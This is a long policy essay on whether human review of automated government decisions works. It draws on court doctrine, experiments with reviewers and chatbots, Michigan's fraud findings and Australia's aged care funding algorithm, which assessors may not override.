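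The asylum figures show that having a human decide every case is not enough to make results fair. They do not show that a computer would do better, since a model trained on these judges' decisions would learn some mixture of their habits. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the general argument that human flaws justify using machines, partly because deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations.

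### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

American courts use a standard test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether the Constitution requires an extra safeguard. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency had described one of his conditions wrongly and already had enough evidence, but it stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that he was entitled to one before his benefits stopped.

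The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. The summary of the judgment in vLex's *Mathews v. Eldridge* lists three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of a further safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

The Court thought the private interest was smaller than in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which had required a hearing before the state stopped welfare payments to people on the edge of subsistence. That comparison is debatable, because half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in savings and other liquid assets in 1965. On the second factor, the Court reasoned that doctors can set out their findings well on paper. The two sides' estimates of the share of decisions later reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The low figure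 counted all decisions, while the high one counted only those that people had appealed beyond a first reconsideration. An agency can therefore have a low overall reversal rate because few people appeal. The Court also warned that the cost of protecting undeserving claimants might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

Some invented numbers make the second and third factors easier to compare. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, 2% of them wrong, and each human review costs $30. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors. The agency can also pick out the 10,000 hardest cases, where 12% of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors.

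| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Cost | Cost per error corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 800 | $3,000,000 | $3,750 |
| The hardest 10,000 | 1,200 | 600 | $300,000 | $500 |
| The other 90,000 | 800 | 200 | $2,700,000 | $13,500 |

The private interest determines whether these costs are worth paying. If a typical error costs a claimant $2,000, the agency should review the hardest cases but not the rest. The same is true if it costs her $5,000. Reviewing everything would cost an average of $3,750 per error corrected, but the last 200 corrections would cost $13,500 each.

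The table leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions they reviewed, reviewing every case would create 980 errors, more than the 800 it corrected. Reviewing only the hardest cases would create 88 and correct 600. The table also leaves out delay. If the agency holds every decision until a reviewer is free, the 98,000 people whose results were right have to wait too. The figures for the hardest cases depend on the agency being able to recognize them, although software can assign high confidence to a wrong result. The supposedly easy cases still contain 800 errors, so the people affected by them need a way to reach someone.

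It also leaves out what the agency could learn from human review. A reviewer who finds the same mistake ten times may have found a fault in the code, and fixing it helps people whose files nobody reviewed. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors and that fairness depends heavily on how the agency manages and monitors its work. He called this the "management side of due process". Reviewing a random sample of the easy cases would be a cheap way to check that they really are easy.

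### What would be lost?

Cost per error measures the human step only as a way of catching errors, but there are several other reasons to want one. A more direct test is to ask what people would lose if the agency removed the step. If they would lose nothing, the step only delays their decisions. The step is needed if, without it, nobody could change the result, give the reasons for it or defend the rule behind it. This test is an inference from the arguments above, not a rule from any statute or judgment.

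The value of a human answer depends on what the person can do in the time available. In Australia's aged care system, for example, assessors visit people at home but have no power to overrule the algorithm's result. The value also depends on whether anyone else could do the same job in time. An earlier check may be unnecessary if an appeal officer can restore a payment within a day, but not if the appeal takes six months.

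In Missouri's interviews, caseworkers explain the programme's complicated definitions and ask for missing documents, so removing the interviews would deprive some applicants of useful help. But refusing people who could not get through protected nobody. Daw and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Los Angeles kept the interview but let applicants call when it suited them, and approvals rose by 6%.

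The test gives no weight to human contact for its own sake, which the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have valued. An agency can offer such contact to anyone who wants it, but requiring it for everyone is harder to justify, because people who only want their money then have to wait for it.

### Four decisions

When an employee has one job and her employer has reported her wages correctly, the law fixes what she owes in income tax, and having an official check the sum before it goes out would only cause delay. Most people would probably not mind the lack of a check. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. But the tax office still needs staff she can reach with queries, because without them an employer's typing error could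 leave her with a wrong bill that nobody would correct. It also needs someone accountable for the program that calculates the tax.

A hardship waiver needs a human decision. Under the American law described in *Mathews*, the government may not recover an overpayment from a person who was not at fault if doing so would be "against equity and good conscience". A computer can collect her income, rent and medical bills, but someone has to judge whether making her pay would be unconscionable. Huq himself would not give this kind of ethical decision to a machine. Without an official, nobody would exercise the power that Congress created. An official is needed most when a waiver would be refused. If the law allowed it, a program could write off every debt below $100 without depriving anyone of a hearing she needed, as long as someone defended the cut-off.

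A human should decide each case of taking a child from its parents, ideally before the child is removed. Back pay can largely make up for a disability benefit stopped by mistake, but no later ruling can undo months of separation. The parents may know things that no database records, such as that a violent partner has moved out, and they need to tell someone who can act on it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* includes child protection referrals among the areas where human oversight is becoming nominal. A risk score like Allegheny County's can still help, for instance by prompting a second look when a social worker's view differs sharply from it. Social workers can be as inconsistent as immigration judges, so there is also good reason for a court to examine the decision. In an emergency, a social worker may have to remove the child first, but the hearing should follow within days.

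An official who signs sixty refusal letters in ten minutes has ten seconds for each. If she cannot read the files, removing her signature would deprive the claimants only of the false impression that someone had considered their cases. The signature may still make the decision legally the minister's, but a statute could do that without a signature.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit rulings is less clear-cut. Software drafts the ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee signs or revises it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee has real power to change the result, but five minutes may not be enough to read a transcript. If she disagrees with the draft, she has to rewrite it and the agency investigates the discrepancy, so signing is much easier. If referees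 nearly always sign without reading the evidence, the step protects claimants no better than the batch of sixty. Nevada could let referees sign the simple rulings quickly and spend the time saved on the disputed ones.

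## What human reviewers do to automated decisions: the evidence

Researchers have begun to study tasks like that of a Nevada referee trying to catch a bad draft in five minutes. They have compared fraud findings made with and without an investigator, given recruiters biased software, and shown caseworkers wrong answers from a chatbot.

Each study can be judged by whether it shows that the reviewer improved the result and whether it shows that the reviewer became answerable for the decision. To measure improvement, a study can compare the combined results of the reviewer and the software with those of either one alone. An agency deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs the comparison with the software alone, but many studies report only the comparison with the reviewer alone. Researchers have measured answerability much less often than accuracy.

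### Deference, selective trust and misplaced blame

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can escape accountability for a faulty tool by blaming the person who was supposed to check it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

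Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. This bias, a common worry at the time, is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from a human or a machine. This pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

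American judges also reject software's advice in some cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges who received a pretrial risk assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. In sentencing, age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. A judge who overrides an algorithm may therefore be rejecting good advice for a bad reason.

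The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied what happens to the human operator after an automated system fails. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for the failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. These cases show how misplaced blame can arise, but not how often it does. They also show why being blamed is different from being answerable. An official who signs a letter every ten seconds can easily be blamed for a wrong one, but she cannot explain it.

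### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system allows a rough comparison, because it made some findings of unemployment fraud by itself and passed other cases to staff. The state later reviewed the findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

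| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled, because cases were not assigned at random. The program referred some cases to an investigator, and those may already have differed from the rest. The agency was also reviewing its own work, and it left out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals. A reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review had put the error rate for computer-only findings at 93%, so the computer-only rate also depends on which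 cases are counted.

The 44% is the more instructive number because it is so high for cases that a person had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures that help explain it. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that the claimant had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Robodebt's averaging produced false debts in much the same way.

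Averaging therefore led to reversal in about a third of all the staff-handled cases reviewed by then, and all other causes combined in about 13%. An investigator who uses the same faulty method as the computer will usually reach the same result.

Some of the other reversals suggest that a more useful check would have involved looking for missing information. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In another 7.5%, the missing information had arrived after the decision and the agency already had it.

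It is unclear whether the investigators were held accountable for anything. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes their cases only as ones that "later included involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant", which could mean anything from one phone call to a full investigation. The clearest personal consequence was for the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, whom the state moved to "special projects" in January 2017. Trained staff have made every fraud finding since August 2015, so a claimant who challenges a finding is at least challenging a conclusion that a person reached.

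### Biased advice in Italy and Germany

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much better controlled test of whether people filter out a machine's biases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they played a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of software to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither.

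Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work alone, 474 to see advice from the fair software and 477 to see advice from the generic software. The last group was told that relying on the generic software might lead them to discriminate.

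Despite that warning, the professionals followed the generic software as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who worked without software favoured women over men. Those who used the fair software showed no gender bias, while those who used the generic software favoured men. The generic software also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair software did not remove bias based on nationality.

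Yet the professionals often ignored the software's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of software, but they earned no more than people who had no software. They ignored the advice too often to benefit from its accuracy, though its bias still influenced their choices.

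Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them, and this tendency was about equally strong with either kind of software or none. Oversight by individuals therefore added their own biases to any in the software.

The setting was artificial, and the participants worked in private companies rather than public agencies. They saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more. The software may have been less accurate than it appeared, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants. These limitations do not account for the main result, because the groups were assigned at random, but a benefits officer with a full file might do better.

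Participants in the experiment did not have to justify their choices to applicants. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They would presumably have had to answer to their managers for a bad hire, but not to a woman they had turned down.

### Caseworkers who see a chatbot's answer

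When a language model produces the answer, the reviewer has to judge fluent prose rather than a number. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how well 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles do this. These caseworkers help people apply for food aid but do not decide claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, and the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

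The unaided caseworkers got 49% of the answers right. Those with the worst chatbots, which were 53% to 73% accurate, got 57%, and those with the best, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. Even poor chatbots therefore improved caseworkers' accuracy on average, but caseworkers with the best chatbots scored about 20 points below what the software would have scored alone.

The researchers also looked separately at 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

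| Difficulty | Right answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The first row should worry an agency most, because three quarters of caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly on their own, but fewer than a third did after reading a wrong suggestion. This comparison included only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

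The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. How often they agreed with it seemed to depend on their own habits rather than on its quality, which explains how the same group could trust wrong answers too much and right answers too little. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

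The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, though in an office they could open the policy manual or phone a colleague. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the material, and more than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too. That is a reasonable choice, and the results were similar without them.

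There is less evidence from everyday use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a chatbot for caseworkers tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. A controlled test cannot show this, because it gives people suggestions whether or not they would have asked for them.

### Unemployment officials in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied officials who decide unemployment claims. When someone in Colorado quits a job and applies for unemployment benefit, an adjudicator often has to ask the claimant and the former employer for more details. The researchers built a language model that suggests topics and drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

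Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, and the researchers chose at random which weeks they worked with the model and which weeks without it. They produced 788 sets of questions. Six members of the state's quality assurance staff then compared sets written for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the quality staff saw no overall improvement in their questions. The adjudicators sped up a little on simple claims, but on complicated ones they used the time saved to edit the draft. All of them said editing was important, which is a better sign of real review than their satisfaction with the tool.

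The quality staff also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions that the agency had sent when it first handled these claims. They preferred the drafts in 54% of comparisons and the original questions in 31%. But the adjudicators in the trial also beat the original questions without any software, by 56% to 26%, so the model's lead over those questions was not by itself a good reason to buy the software. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog and saw the relevant facts laid out on one screen. They may also have been unusually skilled, since managers helped to choose them, or have taken more care because researchers were watching. Magesh and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

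Two adjudicators who said the model often suggested topics they would have missed did improve with it, and caught up with their colleagues. This is encouraging, but it rests on only two people. Also, the claims were already closed, so no adjudicator had to defend her questions to a claimant or an employer.

### Near misses and the cost of disagreeing

Lyu and colleagues heard about a case in which review probably prevented harm. A British social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment of someone's care needs, and the summary "called out something completely different". If she had not read it and noticed the error, the person might have received the wrong care plan.

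The story shows that a reviewer with her own knowledge of a case can catch a serious error, but not how often this happens, because people cannot report near misses they failed to notice. Lyu and colleagues found their interviewees partly through professional contacts, and the person who told this story was describing someone else's experience. Interviewees also said that error rates and near misses rarely came up when councils discussed AI, and a council that does not count them cannot know whether this social worker was typical.

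Some council staff use AI without the council's knowledge. One interviewee said that more than a thousand users a month accessed ChatGPT on a council's network, and others said that staff used such tools secretly. A manager who does not know that software produced an output cannot check whether staff reviewed it.

Interviewees who worked on services for children with disabilities or special educational needs described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. This resembles Elish's crumple zone, although they described a risk rather than an actual case of someone taking the blame.

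An official may also have to answer for disagreeing with software but not for agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to a public register of algorithms, the caseworkers make the final decision. A member of a civil society organization pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which they decide. They might be short of time, and might have to write a report for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from the recommendation. Nobody measured whether this changed their decisions, but a tired caseworker has an obvious reason to accept a recommendation if rejecting it means writing a report.

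Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend that organizations have ways for users to justify their overrides. This is reasonable, because their participants sometimes overrode the fair software to suit their own prejudices. But requiring reasons only for overrides can discourage officials from overriding. An agency could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the official agreed with the software. That would also come closer to making officials answerable for their decisions rather than for disagreeing with the software.

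### The conditions for useful review

People who design oversight largely agree on what reviewers need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among other things, a clear understanding that they may override the software, training on cases where it is known to be wrong, freedom to override it without harming their careers, and information about its limits when they decide. Most such lists also include feedback on past mistakes and enough time. These recommendations are sensible, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

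The Colorado adjudicators did better work without a backlog, but the researchers did not vary how much time the adjudicators had. An experiment that gave some officials two minutes for each file and others twenty would be simple to run, and an agency would learn more from it than from another comparison of software.

The evidence that independent information helps reviewers is somewhat stronger. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. Information the algorithm lacked made these judges' decisions easier to predict, but it made predictions of the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests that the better judges picked out what was relevant, and that more information does not help everyone. Michigan's reversals after contact with claimants also suggest that independent information can help, though they come from a later review,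 not an experiment.

The recruiters and the Los Angeles caseworkers were free to reject every suggestion but still adopted the software's bias and mistakes, so authority alone is not enough. None of these experiments compared people who could override freely with people who faced a penalty or extra paperwork for it, so the concern about Avola remains plausible but untested.

The professionals in the European study said they lacked feedback, because they never learned whether their choices or the software's were right. Feedback may not be a complete remedy. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the same article mentions child welfare experts who did correct erroneous advice. Explaining how an algorithm works is also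 different from telling officials that a particular refusal was wrong. Officials seldom get the second kind of feedback, because appeals reveal so few of their errors.

Agencies also need a better measure of whether review is working than how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, uses this override rate as one test of whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate near zero is a good warning sign, but a higher rate is little evidence that review works. Suppose that two offices each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and that both reject 50, an override rate of 5%. In one office, 40 of the rejected recommendations were wrong. In the other, reviewers reject files at random, so they catch only two or three errors and reject more than 45 correct recommendations.

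A more direct test is to add files with known errors to the reviewers' work and count how many errors they catch. Those files must not affect real claimants, and reviewers should know that the agency does this. The agency would learn how often its reviewers miss errors and could weigh that against the drawbacks of delay. Reviewers would also get the feedback they lack.

### Agents that act over many steps

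In all the experiments described here, people judged one score, draft or suggestion at a time. Someone who does that well may still be unable to supervise an AI agent.

One reason is that small error rates add up. Suppose an agent updates a claimant's award in 20 steps, such as finding her wage records, matching them to her claim, recalculating the award and sending a letter. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in only 82% of cases (0.99²⁰).

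The errors are also harder to see at the end. If the agent matches the claim to another woman's wages at the third step but does everything afterwards correctly, the letter will agree with the calculation, and the calculation with the file. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of earlier research, point out that when one agent's output becomes another's input, errors can spread and grow in ways difficult to detect or trace. A reviewer who compares the letter with the file would approve it. To find the error, she would have to go back to the original wage record, which she has no particular reason to suspect.

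If staff had to approve every step instead, the work would overwhelm the office. With 1,000 cases a day, the agent would need 20,000 approvals. At 37 seconds each, about as long as the Los Angeles caseworkers spent on a question, those approvals would take more than 200 hours a day, or the working day of about 26 people. Staff would probably end up approving steps without reading them.

Human review can also come too late. A draft ruling has no effect until a referee signs it, but an automated agent may suspend a payment or notify another agency partway through its task, before a reviewer sees the result. A reviewer who rejects the result then has to undo those actions, and the claimant may already have missed her rent.

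These problems support Rystrøm and colleagues' view that an agent needs supervision while it runs. The human moves from being "in the loop", approving each decision, to being "on the loop", watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Monitoring takes a different skill from approving, and it depends on some signal that a case needs attention. If the agent decides which cases to flag, it may fail to flag the ones it has misinterpreted.

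An agency can reduce the need for vigilance by limiting what the agent may do. It could let the agent gather records and prepare a recalculation, but require an official to look at the original evidence before any payment stops. It could also check a random sample of cases from start to finish. Both measures are based on how such systems fail, but there is not yet good evidence of how well they work in a benefits office. Rystrøm and colleagues found no evaluations that accurately measure how well agents perform administrative tasks, let alone how well officials supervise them.

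## Australia's aged care algorithm, which assessors may not overrule

Unlike the recruiters and caseworkers in those experiments, the people who assess older Australians for government-funded home care generally cannot reject the software's output. An assessor visits the applicant and completes a questionnaire about them in the software. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the level of ongoing home support that the software calculates, even if they think it is wrong.

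Software called the Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much help a person can get from Support at Home. This programme began on the same day as the Aged Care Act 2024 and pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning. *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary by the Australian National Audit Office, reports that outside organizations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion.

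### From the visit to the funding level

Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain how the tool works. The assessor goes through a long set of questions and, if the answers warrant it, uses one or more of 11 clinical scales. In the pilot, these included tests of mobility, depression, incontinence and memory.

A classification algorithm then assesses the applicant's needs in three layers. The first covers what she can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already being met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third, which are statistical formulas that give each factor a weight.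 The result is a level of Support at Home, a place in an older programme for people who need less help, or no ongoing support. A separate algorithm rates how urgent her case is.

In the last step, a delegate makes the formal decision, approving access to services under section 65 of the Act and setting the funding level under section 78. The delegate must follow the criteria and methods in the Rules. The department told assessment organizations that section 81-10 of the Rules allows only the ongoing level that the tool produces.

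Suppose an assessor visits a man with Parkinson's disease on one of his good mornings. She answers every question as the tool requires, and it puts him at level 3. His daughter has described how much worse he is in the evenings, and the assessor is convinced he needs level 4, but she may not change the level. She can recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. If she finds she entered something wrong, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days. The man can ask the department to reconsider the decision within 28 days of receiving it.

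### How the override disappeared

The decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors received the details much later. The department prepared an email for 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, announcing a revised manual that would "clarify" when they could override the tool. They could override it only to recommend short-term services or residential care.

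Officials drafted blunter answers for their phone calls to assessment organizations. One question they expected began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested reply was that assessors would still use their judgement when filling in the assessment, and that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The drafted answer was that they could not, but that they should consider using culturally appropriate scales.

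The software kept its override button for the permitted uses, and assessors had to give a reason each time they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that fell outside the guidance with the assessor's organization as part of managing its contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor who disagreed with the tool now risked causing trouble for her employer as well as extra paperwork for herself.

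### What 22,002 assessments tested

The department began a three-month pilot in April 2023, mainly to gather data for refining the classification system, and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias. The consultants did not examine the model the department was building from the data.

The pilot collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants (at most about 660 people) completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few others met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

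The consultants understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help decide how far a human would keep final responsibility. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding. An important consideration in their favourable view of the data was that the department might keep a human decision-maker. They wrote that it was out of scope to assess whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

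The department later cited the same assessments to reassure people about removing the override. But the formula came from those assessments, so they don't show how well it works. A proper test would compare the tool's results on new records with, for example, the levels that experienced clinicians would choose without seeing those results.

According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by the opposition Nationals, officials have confirmed in the Senate that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch. The department, however, has cited 22,000 "live trials" and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes to the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the pilot tested the questions, while the objection is to the current formula and its power to decide the result.

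### Why 59% is not the error rate

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests to review decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. It had finalized 606 of them. Aged Care Guide, a website for older people and their families, gives the outcomes, which leave some cases unexplained:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
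| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not in any published category | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on the merits and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. This share does not show how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are not typical of everyone it assesses. They usually believe that their result is wrong, and they have the energy, or a relative with the energy, to object within 28 days. If the department carried out about 200,000 assessments, as it did the year before, reviewers changed fewer than one in a thousand, but this is not the error rate either, because most people never asked for a review. The disability benefit figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge* had the same problem.

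Reviewers may change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer or because the family produced a hospital letter that she had never seen, so a change does not always mean that the algorithm failed. Reviewers may also affirm a decision that any geriatrician would reject. They appear to be bound by the same criteria as the delegate, so they can correct the facts, but if the facts are right they have little basis for choosing another level. The 215 withdrawals could include people who gave up, got a new assessment or died.

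The department could estimate the error rate by having a second clinician assess a few hundred randomly chosen applicants. The sixfold rise in requests is a good reason to do so, even if publicity and unfamiliar rules account for part of it.

### The case for a fixed formula

The government's reasons for a fixed formula are consistency, equity and a limited budget, and they deserve serious consideration. In American immigration courts, results can depend heavily on which judge hears a case. An older person's funding should not depend on how generous her assessor is, or on whether she has an articulate son with her. The formula gives the same funding level to people whose assessors record the same answers.

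The limited budget makes this argument stronger. The Weekly Source (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026, 100,191 people already found eligible by assessors were waiting for ongoing support at their approved level, and another 98,606 were waiting for an assessment. In an invented example, $30 million supports 1,000 people at $30,000 each. If assessors move 100 of them up by $10,000, the extra $1 million can't be used to support another 33 people. An assessor who moves a man up out of kindness sees his real need, but she never meets the people who wait longer as a result.

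Allowing overrides could also push spending steadily upwards, because families thank assessors who raise a level and complain about those who lower it. The assessors work for contractors, who do not pay for the care. A fixed formula makes the cost predictable, and if the department finds a fault in it, one correction helps everyone with the same condition.

The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reported. That is literally true, since the assessor supplies every answer, but relying on those answers weakens the argument that the algorithm makes funding decisions consistent. Two assessors may describe the same man differently, and the tool will then produce two different levels of funding.

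### The case against it

Critics reply that a formula can be consistently wrong. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argues that the system is harming people with motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body. The disease can advance quickly, so a level that suits someone on the day of the visit may be far too low by the time the money arrives. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) mentions a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had rated acceptable. His case concerns the priority algorithm, and the shortage of packages is also partly to blame.

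Another objection concerns accuracy. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 scales has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly right, because if one scale reads a little high and another a little low, the combination can be more accurate than either. Errors do compound if they are in the same direction, or if an early answer determines what the assessor asks next. Early answers do have this effect in the tool. Several scales are used only when the applicant meets certain criteria, so an assessor who misses the first signs of memory loss may never give the test that would have measured it.

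The article's other points are stronger. No study has examined how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need, and the formula may systematically give people less than experts would. Removing the override made funding consistent, but if the formula does give too little, it also removed the means of correcting the shortfall.

The budget argument looks weaker once costs to the rest of the health system are counted. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher charges among the settings that are "accelerating decline". A man who gets too little help in the shower may fall and spend weeks in hospital, which costs taxpayers more than the help would have. The budget can also be changed. Parliament forced the government to release 20,000 more home care packages, according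 to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026).

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported at the time that he was not directly investigating the algorithm, which limited what he could find. He published his report on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes it in detail.

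The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the system turned answers into results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

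He did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. So his report is good evidence that the department could not properly justify the results, but not that most of them were too low. He gave little weight to the department's trials and consultations because they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinize it. The descriptions differ because anyone who has the tool's equations can follow them, unlike the weights of a neural network, but the public did not have them. On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet tell whether independent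 specialists could use it to recalculate someone's level.

### Three ways to bring back a human

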